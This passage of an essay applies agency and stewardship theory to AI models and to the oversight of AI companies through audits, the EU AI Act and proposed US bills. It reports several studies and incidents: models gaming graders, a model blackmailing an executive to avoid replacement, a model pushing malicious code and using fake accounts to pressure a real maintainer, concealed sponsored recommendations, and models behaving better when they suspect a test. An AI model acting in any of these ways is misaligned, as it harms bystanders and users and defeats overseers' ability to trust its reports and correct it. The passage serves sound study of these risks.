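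Højmark and colleagues don't discuss agency theory, but their later version resembles a self-interested agent under a well-designed incentive scheme. A steward would keep the promise in both columns, whereas this kind of agent behaves well for as long as the reward tracks what the principal wants. If the scoring is flawed or absent, there is much less reason to expect good conduct.

The public never used these versions of o3, and safety training might have changed the results. The tests covered coding, the upward trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and a model may seek reward in one setting but not in another. A model that sided with users against the grader would have passed a demanding test, but it could still have a third motive that the test didn't isolate.

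Simpler methods are less reliable. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, the o3 versions wrote about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions directed at the grader in 39–42%, so a principal who relied on written reasoning would miss some cases. Stating the grader's preference in the instructions is also unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one example, a model decided to side with the users because it thought graders would reward that.

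### Does steward-like conduct last under pressure?

There is little direct evidence from managers on Donaldson and Davis's 1991 conjecture that a threat can make a steward self-interested. Krzeminska and Zeyen cite work by Toivonen and Toivonen on cases where people lost trust, stopped acting as stewards and performed worse. This fits the view that stewardship depends on circumstances, but losing trust in an employer is different from facing dismissal.

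Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025, comes closer to testing the conjecture. Researchers placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs of one version, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The misconduct largely disappeared when the same models faced neither replacement nor a conflict between their assigned goals and the company's plans.

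Either factor alone was enough to produce some misconduct, so the conjecture may be too narrow. A delegate can turn against a principal to protect its position or because it is attached to a goal that the principal has abandoned. The second danger comes from attachment to a goal, which stewardship theory counts as a strength.

These scenarios were artificial, and the researchers deliberately left the models few acceptable ways to get what they wanted. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. These figures don't prove that suspecting a test made the model hold back, but they are a reason not to take good behaviour in a test at face value.

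Later models did better in a different kind of test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage, though some scenarios included a threat of replacement. Two Claude models often refused to do the work, but an open refusal is much easier for a principal to deal with than sabotage. Sabotaging research is a different act from blackmail, so comparing the two sets of results can't show how much models improved.

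AISI had an incident of its own in July 2026, while testing models on a security challenge in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given the models internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had also switched off the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and Scientific American reported that AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

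Nobody had threatened Mythos 5 with replacement, so the incident doesn't fit the 1991 conjecture. The pressure came from a difficult task, and the model showed no sign of pursuing any goal other than completing it.

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated, so its attack may have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by resuming the task from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack,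 it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A lack of information doesn't explain the attacks. Mythos 5 could answer a direct question correctly and then act against its answer. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they did not test this. Whatever the cause, a principal who interviewed these models about their values would have learned little about how they would act at work.

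The model's reasoning wasn't a reliable guide either. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding tool, although many human programmers use such tools. Carelessness should have produced some errors in the other direction, so the pattern looks more like motivated reasoning, in which the desired conclusion comes first. This also makes monitoring harder, because an overseer who reads the reasoning may accept the excuse.

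Newer Anthropic models attacked less, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack at all in this comparison, but the newer models also showed more awareness that they might be in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues think the awareness may explain part of it. A clean record in a test that the model can recognise won't settle which explanation is right.

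Bad behaviour in a test is more informative. A model that attacks a supposedly simulated person might do so because nobody can get hurt, but Mythos 5 used the same excuse when the person was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

Evaluators can learn more from good behaviour when their tests are harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues found that none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish simulated coding work from records of real use. It is difficult to keep simulations this realistic as models improve. In the later study of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

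## Trust and control in governing AI companies

Even if tests could establish that an AI agent was a loyal steward, its user would still need to know whom it was loyal to. In the 1997 theory, the steward serves the organisation, and an AI company's goals can differ from those of its customers and the public. If a company earns more the longer people talk to its chatbot, a perfect steward of that company would keep them talking even when they needed sleep.

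### Whom a steward serves

An AI agent that seems to work only for its user may also favour its developer, the supplier of the underlying model or an advertiser. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call such parties "shadow principals". Users who believe they alone control the AI agent have no reason to look for this influence or correct for it. Search engines and social media raised the same problem, but companies may have a stronger commercial motive to influence AI agents. An AI agent that shops on someone's behalf doesn't give advertisers the human attention they pay for, so Stocker and Lehr think companies may redirect their advertising budgets towards influencing the agents.

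US law lets a delegate serve several principals only if all of them give informed consent, and users can't consent to a shadow principal they don't know about. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, add that this influence goes deeper with AI agents than with people. An outsider can bribe or persuade a human broker, but a developer shapes an AI agent's reasoning directly through training, and the business that deploys it can add instructions that the user never sees. They cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. The models also promoted payday loans when instructed to. They did this through omission and slanted framing rather than outright lies, so a customer would have had trouble noticing.

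Strangers can redirect an AI agent too. In another study that Cheong and colleagues cite, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing data such as bank details and medical records after someone other than the owner made a request and called it urgent. An AI agent processes its owner's instructions and a stranger's message in the same way, and it can't reliably tell who is entitled to give it orders.

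Undivided loyalty to the user would not solve the problem. Cheong and colleagues point out that an AI agent that ignored its developer's safety limits to serve its user could endanger everyone else. Someone has to set those limits, and at present that is mostly the developer, so the developer's own loyalties matter a great deal.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of AI assistants owe their users fiduciary duties. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who must act in another person's interest because that person relies on their judgement and can't adequately protect themselves. Lange thinks developers take on this role when they design an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites reliance over weeks or months. Four duties follow:

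- Loyalty forbids the developer to let its interest in keeping people engaged shape the assistant at their expense.
- Care requires it to look for harms that build up too slowly for a user to notice, such as growing delusions.
- Good faith limits the purposes for which it may revise an assistant that people have come to rely on.
- Candour requires it to tell users about important changes.

A developer can breach these duties without harming anyone. A trustee who puts trust money into a business they personally profit from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds and so causes no agency loss, because nobody can rely on a judgement made under that conflict.

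Lange argues that developers should eliminate conflicts of interest where they can. Otherwise, they should keep the conflict from affecting decisions, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour. If that also fails, they must stop the activity. Separation is harder here than in financial advice, where the adviser's commission is distinct from the advice, because a company that trains an assistant to maximise engagement builds the conflict into the product.

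Lange doesn't use stewardship theory, but the proposal asks for steward-like conduct without assuming steward-like motives. Its main weakness is enforcement. Stanford HAI, a university institute that also wants a duty of loyalty for developers, noted in August 2026 that no rules require developers to disclose conflicts of interest. Critics of earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries objected that the conflict between users' interests and the company's is structural, and that the fiduciary label could displace stronger measures. Lange responds by limiting the proposal to extended use of assistants and treating it as a complement to regulation. That makes the duties easier to specify, but it doesn't remove the conflict, because companies that run assistants also have shareholders. The duties also cover only users, so they don't protect someone harmed by another person's AI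 agent.

### The case for trusting the companies

The public didn't hire the AI companies, so its relationship with them is looser than the one between shareholders and a manager. But the public still depends on decisions it can't make itself, and the people who best understand the newest models mostly work for the companies that built them. A legislator who writes a detailed safety test may choose a poor measure or one that is out of date within a year, while a company can change its procedures in a week.

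Companies sometimes act on safety without being forced to. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents. Delay is expensive in a competitive industry, so this is better evidence of good intentions than a mission statement. However, both companies were reporting on themselves and had reputations to repair.

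Some companies have also tried to limit their own future decisions through a mission, a published safety policy or an unusual board. Anthropic has all three. In the design it announced in 2023, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a growing number of the company's directors and eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the business. The trust can put people on the board who take the mission seriously, and a majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive.

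Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't run the company or approve model releases, and its trustees rely on the company for most of their information. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. But under Delaware law only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce that balance, so the public, which is the intended beneficiary, can't sue, and it has no vote either.

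In terms of the two theories, the trust is mainly a way to select stewards. The trustees who select them are free of one obvious conflict of interest, but they still have to judge candidates' motives, which is as hard for them as for any employer. They also choose their own successors.

### The case for control

OpenAI had a similar safeguard, a non-profit board that controlled the business and had a duty to benefit humanity. The safeguard failed its most important test in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, left the board. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves* (2024), an essay in The Economist, they concluded that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments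 need to regulate.

Two of their successors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied that an outside law firm's review had rejected the idea that safety concerns made the dismissal necessary. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, a board with full legal authority could not sustain its decision against employees and investors with money at stake. Anthropic's trust also acts through a board, so it could meet the same resistance.

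The pressure has grown since then. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Basu adds that, on the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

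A company that releases a model early collects the revenue, while other people may bear much of the harm. Jensen and Meckling describe a milder version of this incentive, in which a founder buys a grander office once outside shareholders are paying part of the bill. Investors who distrust a founder can at least pay less for the shares, but people whose hospital or bank is hacked by a model they never used can't protect themselves this way.

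Private information makes the problem worse. In the public version of its August 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In a private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that a factor above two seemed plausible. The public wording was consistent with that estimate but left out how close it was to two and how uncertain it was. The public learned of the difference because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of that July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

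### Arrangements between trust and control

Current arrangements combine the two approaches in different proportions. The table gives their position in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Status | Who can inspect | Who can impose a penalty | What rests on good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed by six companies; voluntary | Auditors the companies hire; committees of their boards | Nobody, under the accord itself | Choosing a capable auditor, giving it access and acting on its findings |
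| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Published in November 2026 | METR, with access Anthropic granted | Nobody; METR can publish criticism | Granting access, and redacting only what needs to stay secret |
| EU AI Act | Law; enforcement powers in force since August 2026 | The European Commission and experts it appoints | The Commission | Accurate records and incident reports; conduct during internal research |
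| MONITOR Act | Proposed US bill | A new federal regulator | The regulator could block a release | Nothing yet; later, much of the evidence submitted for approval |

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed. Trump called the accord morally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirements but leaves open the possibility of later laws.

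In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord is therefore structured as control-based governance but relies on trust to work. The public dates help somewhat, because outsiders can see whether a company has missed one.

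Auditors also need standards to audit against. An accountant can check a company's books against established accounting rules, but Cotra argues that AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can confirm that a company runs the tests it claims to run, which is useful but doesn't establish that the tests would catch a dangerous model.

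METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a capable outsider can learn when a company cooperates. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

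Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose when they depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

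The redactions might come from a steward or from a self-interested agent, since a company worried about an AI race would keep such information from its rivals, and so would a company that wanted to stay ahead of them. METR's record still gives some reason to trust its verdict. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The terms of METR's reviews have also improved. For an earlier review, published in October, METR saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

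Lange has a stricter standard for reviewers who check how well a developer monitors harm to users. They should have no commercial relationship with the developer, full access to the relevant data and the authority to publish what they find. METR nearly met the first two conditions but not the third. Its access also depended on an invitation, and a company with more to hide might not issue one. Secrecy and outside checking are compatible if a public authority can see the unredacted evidence and has a legal duty to protect it.

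The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission some control over providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission can demand documents from them and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. If the company thinks it has a one in four chance of paying that, the expected fine is €300 million, which could be less than it gains by releasing a model a few months early. Losing access to the European market would probably deter it more.

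These powers are new. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after AI agents from both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The cases may expose a gap in the Act, which exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these tests. If they are right, the Commission has the least authority while a company is finding out what a new model can do.

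The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) counts it among three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. An approval requirement shifts the burden of uncertainty from the regulator to the company. A regulator that can only fine a company afterwards has to find the problem, perhaps after the harm. With approval, the company has to make its case before release, which is a large advantage if one misplaced act of trust could be catastrophic. However, the requirement may delay useful models.

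A rule that applies only at release would not cover a dangerous model that a company uses internally. It would also need a regulator able to judge the evidence. Until better tests exist, officials would often have to choose between accepting the company's own assessment and holding back a model that may be safe.
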